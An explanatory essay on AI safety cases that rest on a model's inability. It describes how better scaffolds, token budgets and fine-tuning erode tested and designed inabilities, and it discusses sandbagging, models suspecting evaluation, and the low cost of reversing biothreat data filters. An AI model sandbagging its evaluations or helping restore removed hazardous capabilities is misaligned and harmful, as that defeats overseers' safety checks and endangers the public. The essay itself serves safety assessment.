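# Withdrawing credit for AI inability as elicitation methods improve

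## What crediting an AI inability means

Developers of AI systems sometimes justify a release by arguing that the system cannot do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon. They may have built it to lack that capability, for instance by leaving certain texts out of its training data, and then run tests to confirm that the capability is missing. The test results can become outdated because people keep finding better ways to elicit performance from existing models. A model that failed every test in March may pass some of them in November without having been changed. Withdrawing credit for an AI inability means noticing when this has happened and reconsidering the decisions that relied on the old result. Nuclear regulators have long dealt with a related problem, since a reactor's permission to operate depends partly on claims about components that age.

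The claim that a system cannot do something usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample case for AI about cyberattacks. Its claims are statements about the world, ranging from a vague one at the top (the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk) to checkable ones at the bottom (the system scored below a given level on a given set of tasks). An argument connects higher claims to lower ones. It may break a broad claim into smaller ones, or replace a claim about the real world with a claim about a test, on the assumption that the test resembles the world closely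 enough. Evidence, such as test results or independent reviews, supports the lowest claims. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence. For example, one defeater in the sample case is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system does badly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also requires a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system and in what form.

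Goemans and colleagues build their case on an inability argument, which is the claim that the system "is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A control argument is the weaker claim that the system cannot do X while existing safeguards are in place. A trustworthiness argument is the claim that the system could do X but will not. Their sample inability claim concerns a data analyst with little or no security training, a budget of $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that the system cannot enable this analyst to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a security professional with one to three years of experience can.

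Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had already set out what this kind of argument needs in *Safety Cases*. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways an unrestricted copy of the system could cause a catastrophe, and designs proxy tasks so that a system that fails them could not cause a catastrophe in those ways. The system must fail those tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of success), and there must be reason to think that fine-tuning would have brought out the capability. The inability must last throughout deployment. Finally, the red team must be about as inventive as the people who will later use the system. Clymer and colleagues concede that this is hard to show, because a red team will probably not find the best scaffold (the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act in many steps). They propose that developers either show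 that future scaffolds will add little, or monitor progress in scaffolds and reassess.

### Designed and tested inability

An argument of this form can work for a model that nobody tried to make weak. In an argument from tested inability, the model fails the tests and the developer infers that it cannot do the task. Laboratories long relied on this inference, at least implicitly, as Lawrence Chan of the evaluation non-profit METR observed in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (early 2025). But a test score records what a model managed to do, so it gives a lower bound on the model's ability, and the safety case needs an upper bound. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, concludes that benchmarks "often fail to establish true upper bounds". The inference has since become shakier. By July 2026 Chan was warning,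 in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that models cheat more in tests and learn when somebody is evaluating them.

A designed inability comes with a reason for the failure, which is that the developer built the system in a way that left it without the capability. Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, object that AI safety cases rest on the developer having found nothing wrong at release. Aircraft engineers base their case on decisions made throughout development, and test flights that don't crash are only one part of it. That seems right, but testing is still necessary. A training-data filter may have missed material, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes uncertainty about how particular training data give rise to particular capabilities. So a designed inability is best thought of as a tested inability with a causal explanation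 that can also be wrong.

Developers can design an inability into a model in several ways. Data filtering removes hazardous material before the model can learn from it. The filter can drop whole documents or single tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters tokens, which keeps the harmless text around them. Knowledge localisation, the subject of *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), confines hazardous knowledge during training to a chosen set of the model's parameters, which the developer then removes. Unlearning trains a model to lose a capability it has already acquired. Developers can also build a narrow model by training it for only one field.

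These methods work better against some dangers than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, filtering may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as assistance with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. The methods are difficult to apply to cyberattacks because the coding skill that makes a model commercially valuable is largely the skill an attacker wants.

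There is also some disagreement about whether unlearning counts as an inability. Clymer and colleagues list it as a control measure instead. If they are right, the developer must show that the model would still be incapable after someone reversed the unlearning, because the inability has to hold "absent any safeguards". Treating unlearning as a designed inability is defensible only where reversing it takes substantial resources.

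Refusals and filters placed around a capable model are different from inability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's two newest products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A tester who found Fable unhelpful with a cyberattack would have measured the safeguards and learned almost nothing about what the model can do. Refusals are also unstable. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. The remedy, found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, is to test a model both before and after its safeguards are added.

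### Credit, and the date attached to it

Credit is the weight a developer may give a feature when arguing in a safety case that the risk is acceptable. A developer who takes full credit for a model's inability can leave out safeguards that a model with the capability would need, while one who takes partial credit can use lighter versions of them.

How much credit an inability deserves depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, whether by prompting, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning or more computation. Goemans and colleagues define the most demanding standard of elicitation as the use of methods "currently considered to yield best performance", and the word "currently" ties every result to a date. Let T be the score at which the inability claim fails, and S(e) the model's score under elicitation method e. The elicitation margin at date t is then

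M(t) = T − max S(e), with the maximum taken over all methods e known at date t.

Old elicitation methods remain available as new ones are developed, so for a fixed model and a fixed test, the maximum score can rise but never fall. Any rise shrinks the margin below the score at which the claim of inability fails. Suppose that score is 50 per cent and the best current method gets the model to 20, leaving a margin of 30 points. If a new scaffold gets the same model to 35, the margin halves to 15.

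Buhl and colleagues sketch one way to allow for this. Their sample case includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and another for further training that uses over 10 per cent of the pre-training computation, or more than 10^25 operations for the model they imagine. Once progress has used up the buffers, the credit expires and the developer must prepare a new safety case. They do not claim that the sketch would be adequate for a real system, and the one-year forecast of scaffold progress could itself be wrong.

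### How a designed inability fails

The developer can leave the model exactly as it was and the inability may still fail, in one of three ways.

The capability may have been hidden rather than absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. A developer who claims to have removed a capability by training the model to do badly at a task may only have added another wrapper. Filtering the training data can also leave a capability hidden, if enough hazardous text slipped through for the model to learn from and testers never found the prompt or scaffold that would reveal it. The model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to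 be capable of this, but that judgment is now dated. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's late 2026 finding that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Although this suspicion is not itself sandbagging, it removes one reason for ruling sandbagging out.

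A model may also truly lack a capability that someone with access to its weights, or to a fine-tuning service, can easily restore by training a copy on the missing material. An inability that a hobbyist can reverse in an afternoon deserves little credit, even if every test of the original model was sound. The data, computation and money needed to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one vary greatly with how the capability was removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning does, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites an experiment in which a filtered model was ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as the best safeguards added after training.

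A model may also gain a capability from outside sources. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names online retrieval as one way a model trained without a dangerous capability may acquire it anyway. Documents, specialised software and the answers of another, unfiltered model can also supply what was missing. The claim of inability may then remain true of the model on its own but be false of the system people use, so testing the model without tools cannot establish that the system lacks the capability. How much an outside source restores presumably depends on what was missing, since a document supplies facts more readily than skill.

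### Inability claims in late 2026

In the *Transformer* article, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the looser prediction that such arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. His forecast has come true for leading general models and cyberattacks, and partly true for biology.

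OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate biological evaluations for the company's two risk thresholds, High and Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the verdicts. Anthropic uses different thresholds, which its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applies the same thresholds.

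| Model (2026) | Treated as having | Judged to fall short of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical cyber; High biology and chemistry; High AI self-improvement | Critical biology and chemistry |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical cyber; High biology and chemistry | Critical biology and chemistry; High AI self-improvement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1; Anthropic's strongest cyber capabilities up to its release | CB-2; the research ability of Anthropic's own staff |
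| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1; cyber performance at or above that of Mythos 5.1 | CB-2; "no indication" of novel offensive cyber capabilities |

The right-hand column lists inability claims, which mostly rest on testing rather than design. Anthropic keeps Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because it shares several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, a judgment it held "with some uncertainty". Another inability claim concerns the models' own conduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

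Designed inability matters most below the frontier. The safety case for an open-weight model, which anyone may download and modify, has to rely heavily on it, because the developer cannot monitor copies that others run and fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline once others have copied it, and conclude that its safety case needs more foresight. Even if the developer later withdrew credit for the inability, the model could remain available.

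A specialised model may deserve credit for inability outside its field, but specialisation is not evidence of inability within it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-sciences model and includes sections on trust-based access and on biological and chemical safeguards. A model incapable in that field would have little need for these measures.

The remaining case is reduced versions of stronger models, where the reduction can be brief. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model could not chain exploits together as Mythos 5 could, and that its safeguards triggered 85 per cent less often than Fable's, which is roughly a form of partial credit. Mowshowitz also judged the model closer to Mythos 5 than to its own predecessor on dangerous tasks, and predicted that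 the approach "won't work for long". On 1 September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations. Three weeks later Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reported. Because Opus 5.5 is a new model, this shows how soon a developer may stop holding a product line back, not that anyone overcame the inability of Opus 5 itself.

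The older models stay in use, however. According to Help Net Security, when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic has a weaker model answer it (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Those models have their own safeguards, but the arrangement presumably also depends on their being less able to do harm with the same request. The methods for getting the most out of Opus 4.8 will change even though the model stays the same.

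## How better elicitation raises a fixed model's capability

The elicitation margin a developer needs depends on how much a model's performance can improve after its main training has ended. Before 2023, the evidence was scattered across papers that each introduced one technique and tested it on a few benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five kinds of technique: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They converted each improvement into the additional training computation that would have produced the same gain, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may not represent the same progress as ten on a test of general knowledge.

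They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches performance p* with the help of some technique, and a model without the technique would need computation C′ to reach p*. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train. Adding tools therefore improved performance by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning used roughly 0.1 per cent as much computation as the original training.

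Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and for many the equivalent increase was more than 20-fold. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks and required no further training. Training a model on human feedback was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually used under 1 per cent of the original training compute. The amount of compute an attacker uses is therefore a poor guide to how much capability they gain, which complicates any buffer defined by an amount of further training, such as the one Buhl and colleagues sketch.

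These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their definition assumes that models use their training computation optimally, which may not be true of published models. And a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the computation, since a calculator helps with little else. Narrow gains still matter to a safety case, because an inability argument usually concerns a narrow capability.

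### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

In 2024 two Google security researchers overturned Meta's published finding that language models were poor at exploiting software flaws. In Meta's tests, called CyberSecEval 2, a model received a program's source code and had to reply, without writing out any reasoning, with a single input that would crash or subvert the program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the tests involving buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for its data. Meta concluded that such models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

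Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, ran some of the same models in a scaffold called Naptime. It let a model reason at length, look through the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, over up to 16 steps. An automatic check tested whether the attack had worked, so the model could make several independent attempts and keep any that succeeded.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption (corrected tasks) |
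|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt, more reliable crash detection | – | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 (with that detection) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Repeated attempts alone raised the buffer-overflow score from 0.02 to 0.20, and all of those successes were partial solutions. Tools and room to reason raised it to 0.71 in a single attempt. The headline rise in the memory-corruption score, from 0.24 to 0.76, needs more careful reading, because GPT-4 Turbo itself scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and some of the tasks had an unintended easy solution. Once Glazunov and Brand removed that solution, the model scored 0.55. About a third of the rise from 0.12 to 0.55 came from detecting crashes more reliably, which improves the scoring rather than the model's work.

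Prompting alone could make a large difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 on buffer overflows after 20 attempts in Naptime. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, the score rose as high as 0.72. They also noticed that smaller models struggled to coordinate the tools, which suggests that weak models benefit less from elaborate scaffolds. But a missing instruction caused much of Flash's apparent weakness, which a tester could easily have attributed to the model itself.

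Palisade Research, a non-profit, overturned another low score the same year with simpler methods. The score was on InterCode-CTF, a collection of capture-the-flag exercises in which the solver succeeds by finding a hidden string. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) compares three designs. One gave the model ten steps and ten attempts, another alternated reasoning with action over five attempts, and the last added planning to the second. Palisade left out some exercises, so the overall success rate depends on whether those are counted.

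Both corrections relied on methods that were already known when the low scores appeared: giving the model a debugger or another attempt. Some apparent progress in elicitation is therefore testers doing what they could have done from the start, and a developer can reduce that part by testing more thoroughly before claiming credit.

In 2026, a model's score can still depend heavily on the set-up used to test it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must work out. In September its organiser, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, or test scaffolds, and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard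 harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The memory arrangements mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness. An outside tester without the developer's memory features could thus report an inability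 that customers with those features would not find.

### Fine-tuning and capabilities hidden on purpose

A better scaffold can raise a model's score, but the increase doesn't show how much capability remains undiscovered, because nobody knows the model's true maximum. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding a capability of known size. They trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the models without the password, and compared the results with the models' performance when given the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

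When answers were long, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because such short answers carry little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password. The models improved quickly at explaining mistakes in code but remained well below their performance with the password.

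Poor demonstrations recovered less of the model's capability, however many the researchers supplied. This is a problem when a model may know more than its testers, because they then can't write good demonstrations. When Anthropic tested Claude 3, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the tests' conclusions.

Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one may use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers started from a model that output random tokens.

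Real hidden capabilities are probably harder to recover than password-locked ones. A password lock may be a simple rule that a little training overrides. Small models that had the lock from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment with ten models, some of which underperformed on purpose. Training-based elicitation worked there too, but the paper cautions that the locked models may have been easier to elicit from than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. If a tester fine-tunes a suspect model and finds no improvement, that rules out a simple lock but not much more.

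### Computation at the time of use

A tester also decides how long a model may work, usually by capping the tokens it can process in one attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular (March 2026), reports that about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The sample inability claim from Goemans and colleagues allows its novice attacker $1,000, which would pay for about a hundred such attempts.

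Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add roughly 5.4 points. If an inability claim would fail once the model scored 20 per cent, the margin would be 15 points at 2 million tokens and zero at about 14 million. Closing that margin would require paying for a longer attempt but no new elicitation method, and the price of tokens has been falling.

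The gains are larger when measured by the length of task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Since longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59 per cent on such simulated attacks when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

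Some published scores come from tests that deliberately restrict the model. In May 2026 AISI acknowledged that its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold artificially lowered success rates. It kept the cap because, without it, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a task length. That is a sensible way to compare models, but the resulting scores can't be used in a safety case as evidence of what a model is unable to do.

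Outside cyberattacks, the effect varies a great deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Average scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many disciplines. The gains differed widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. Scores on two programming tests rose by about a point or less, but testers already give those tests large budgets, and AISI found that scores on them rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

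Feedback explains part of this variation. In one condition the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and in another they told it only that they had saved the answer. Answering repeatedly added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9 points overstate the practical gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the model's answers was right, and a user who didn't know the answer couldn't have picked it out. AISI suspects that extra computation helps less where feedback is slow or noisy. Someone attacking a computer system usually learns quickly whether the attack has worked, while someone attempting laboratory biology presumably waits longer for a less certain result. If AISI is right, a finding that a model can't carry out cyberattacks would go out of date sooner than a similar finding about biology.

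Davidson and colleagues left open whether the gains from their techniques depend on how much computation went into the model. In the 2026 experiments, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. So an older model may stop benefiting from extra tokens sooner than its successors. Cyberattacks are again the exception. All ten models that attempted the institute's capture-the-flag tasks, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens.

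### Drawing out a capability and creating one

All of these methods can raise a score, but they may do much less for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, a prompt that asks a model to act as a professional translator may draw out its existing knowledge of French, while a prompt that contains a French-English dictionary supplies that knowledge.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) extends this distinction to training. It defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can produce in practice, within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more likely, while creation enlarges the set. The type of training doesn't determine which has happened, because a model may learn something new by imitating examples,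 and rewarding a model for success may only make it repeat more often what it could already do.

Their mathematics borrows the physicist's notion of free energy, which balances a system's energy against its disorder. In training, the balance is between earning reward and staying close to the original model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, R(y) the reward for that response, and β the strength of the pull towards the original model. The best balance gives each response a new probability

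q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

A rare response a then becomes more likely than a common response b only if

R(a) − R(b) > β · ln(p₀(b)/p₀(a)).

If b was originally 10,000 times as likely as a, the reward for a must exceed the reward for b by about 9.2β. If the original probability of a was zero, no reward is large enough.

Language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can reach in practice and distinguish four situations. The model may already behave in the desired way reliably, so training only makes it more consistent. It may do so rarely, so repeated attempts can reveal the behaviour and training can make it common. The behaviour may require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which the model needs search, planning or tools to get through. Or the behaviour may be out of reach, so adjusting the probabilities of existing behaviour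 won't produce it. The password experiments fit this account, since reinforcement learning worked where the locked model sometimes succeeded and failed where it produced random tokens.

The boundary is hard to use because it moves with the token budget, and Li and Liu offer no single way to measure it. A behaviour that is out of reach at 2 million tokens may be merely rare at 50 million. If an inability argument doesn't state a budget, it is unclear whether a later success refutes the claim or falls outside it.

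When a developer has filtered hazardous material out of a model's training data, the effect of an elicitation method depends mainly on whether it brings in new information. Clearer instructions, repeated attempts and longer reasoning use only what the model has already learned. They may help it work out something that follows from general science, but they are unlikely to recover an arbitrary detail that appeared only in the removed documents. The evidence from tests of knowledge is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues tested models without tools on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and extra computation helped on one but barely on the other.

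Tools can give a model information it lacks. When Toolformer beat GPT-3 on factual knowledge, it could consult a separate question-answering system, so the result doesn't show that the model itself contained the facts. A debugger, by contrast, mostly gives a model information about the program it is working on. Re-testing a filtered model with a debugger but no search engine may therefore miss the more important change.

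Fine-tuning can draw out a capability or create one, depending on the data. Training a filtered model on enough of the removed material can restore the missing capability. Training an older model on a newer model's outputs can also make it more capable, and Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 from training a small model on a larger model's explanations. But a handful of demonstrations contains too little to teach a field. If a filtered model regained dangerous performance after four examples, the filter most likely never removed the capability, in which case the developer should not have taken credit for the inability.

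## What it costs to restore a removed capability

How much credit a filter deserves depends on how hard it is to restore the missing capability by fine-tuning. The usual measure is the data, computation and money needed to bring the capability back to the level of an unfiltered model. Measuring this properly takes two models of the same size, one trained with the removed material and one without, because the first sets the level that counts as restored. Training both is expensive, and some well-known results have no unfiltered model for comparison.

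Computation is the easiest part to price. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Then

GPU-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in an hour, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that training achieves.

Restoring a removed capability can be cheap, as a study from October 2026 shows. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models to predict missing amino acids in a protein, much as a language model predicts missing words. They trained some models on proteins of every kind and others with viral proteins left out. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins until they matched the unfiltered models at predicting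 viral proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). An H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 3.56 exaFLOPs per hour at peak speed, or 1.21 at 34 per cent utilisation. At that rate, the fine-tuning would take 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost between $47 and $79 at $4 an hour. The longest fine-tuning run used 1.31 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent of what the model had seen in pretraining.

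Each input to this calculation can change while the model stays the same. Maiwald and colleagues chose 34 per cent as a cautious figure, and at 40 per cent the cost falls to between $39 and $67. If the rental price of a chip halves, so does the cost. A recovery cost should therefore be reported with its date, as an elicitation margin should.

The cost of restoring a capability also depends on the attack. At any date, it is the cost of the cheapest method known by then, so a new method can lower it but not raise it. An experiment that restores a capability for $79 shows that the cost is at most $79. A developer who wants credit needs evidence of a minimum cost, which is much harder to get. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning all of the model's parameters, and consider it plausible that cheaper ones exist.

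The formula also leaves out data and skilled labour. Maiwald and colleagues reasonably excluded the cost of finding and preparing the protein sequences, because most of them are public. For other kinds of material, the data can cost far more than the computation.

### From unlearning to filtering in language models

Early attempts to remove knowledge from language models mostly used unlearning. In 2024 several teams showed that this did little to stop someone who could fine-tune the model from recovering the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, summarise the evidence by saying that existing techniques can "consistently be undone within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer". Tests that used only prompting would have made unlearning look more effective. When Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in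 Unlearning Methods*, put reworded questions to models treated with eight unlearning methods, only one method clearly failed.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a capability takes longer to restore in a model that has never read the relevant material. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two suspect terms, which were about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. A stricter version removed every flagged document. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

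The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about biological threats. In the original multiple-choice version of the threat questions, a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent by guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore first discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

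The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as those protected by the best post-training methods. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. The post-training protections quickly wore off, but the filtered models' scores on threat questions did not change. Post-training had only hidden the capability, since it returned without any relevant data. The filtered models seem to have lacked the knowledge, at least as far as this test could show.

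Even so, the filter gave no protection when the prompt contained the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and paired each with a passage that contained the answer, and filtered models answered them well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, blocked such answers. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but the combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

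O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact in one document, but it seems less so for a model that can search and combine many documents faster than its user could. When a filtered model is deployed with a search tool, it takes almost no effort to recover any knowledge the tool can find, whatever the fine-tuning experiments show.

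### One experiment, two prices

O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps is, in absolute terms, "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Someone equipped to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more for very little money. The four fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Fourteen months after that paper, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one run updating all the parameters would take close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour, and concluded that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. A separate calculation gives a similar figure. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or a little over 10 hours on an H100 at 34 per cent utilisation.

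The revised cost estimate involved no new attack, and the filter kept its advantage over its rivals. But a safety case that reported only that advantage would have given readers a much more favourable impression than one that also reported the $50 cost.

The first of two weak points in the re-pricing is that the two papers describe the result differently. O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resist fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, which was the length of the attack. Maiwald and colleagues report that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps. If the attack did not restore all of the lost performance, full recovery would cost more than the attack's $50 price.

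The other is data. Maiwald and colleagues assume a suitable dataset is already available, but they note that this may not always be true and that some attackers could not fine-tune a language model at all. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with about 24,000 documents that other researchers had assembled as a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, in a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. They infer that collecting good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and much expert time, and that truly hazardous material might be even harder to obtain. They also admit that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works.

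If they are right, computation accounts for well under 1 per cent of the total recovery cost, and the credit due to the filter depends almost entirely on how scarce the data is. That credit could then disappear in a day if someone published a good dataset.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Later work tried to increase the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a removed capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It compared removing whole documents with two ways of filtering individual tokens. One kept medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank marker.

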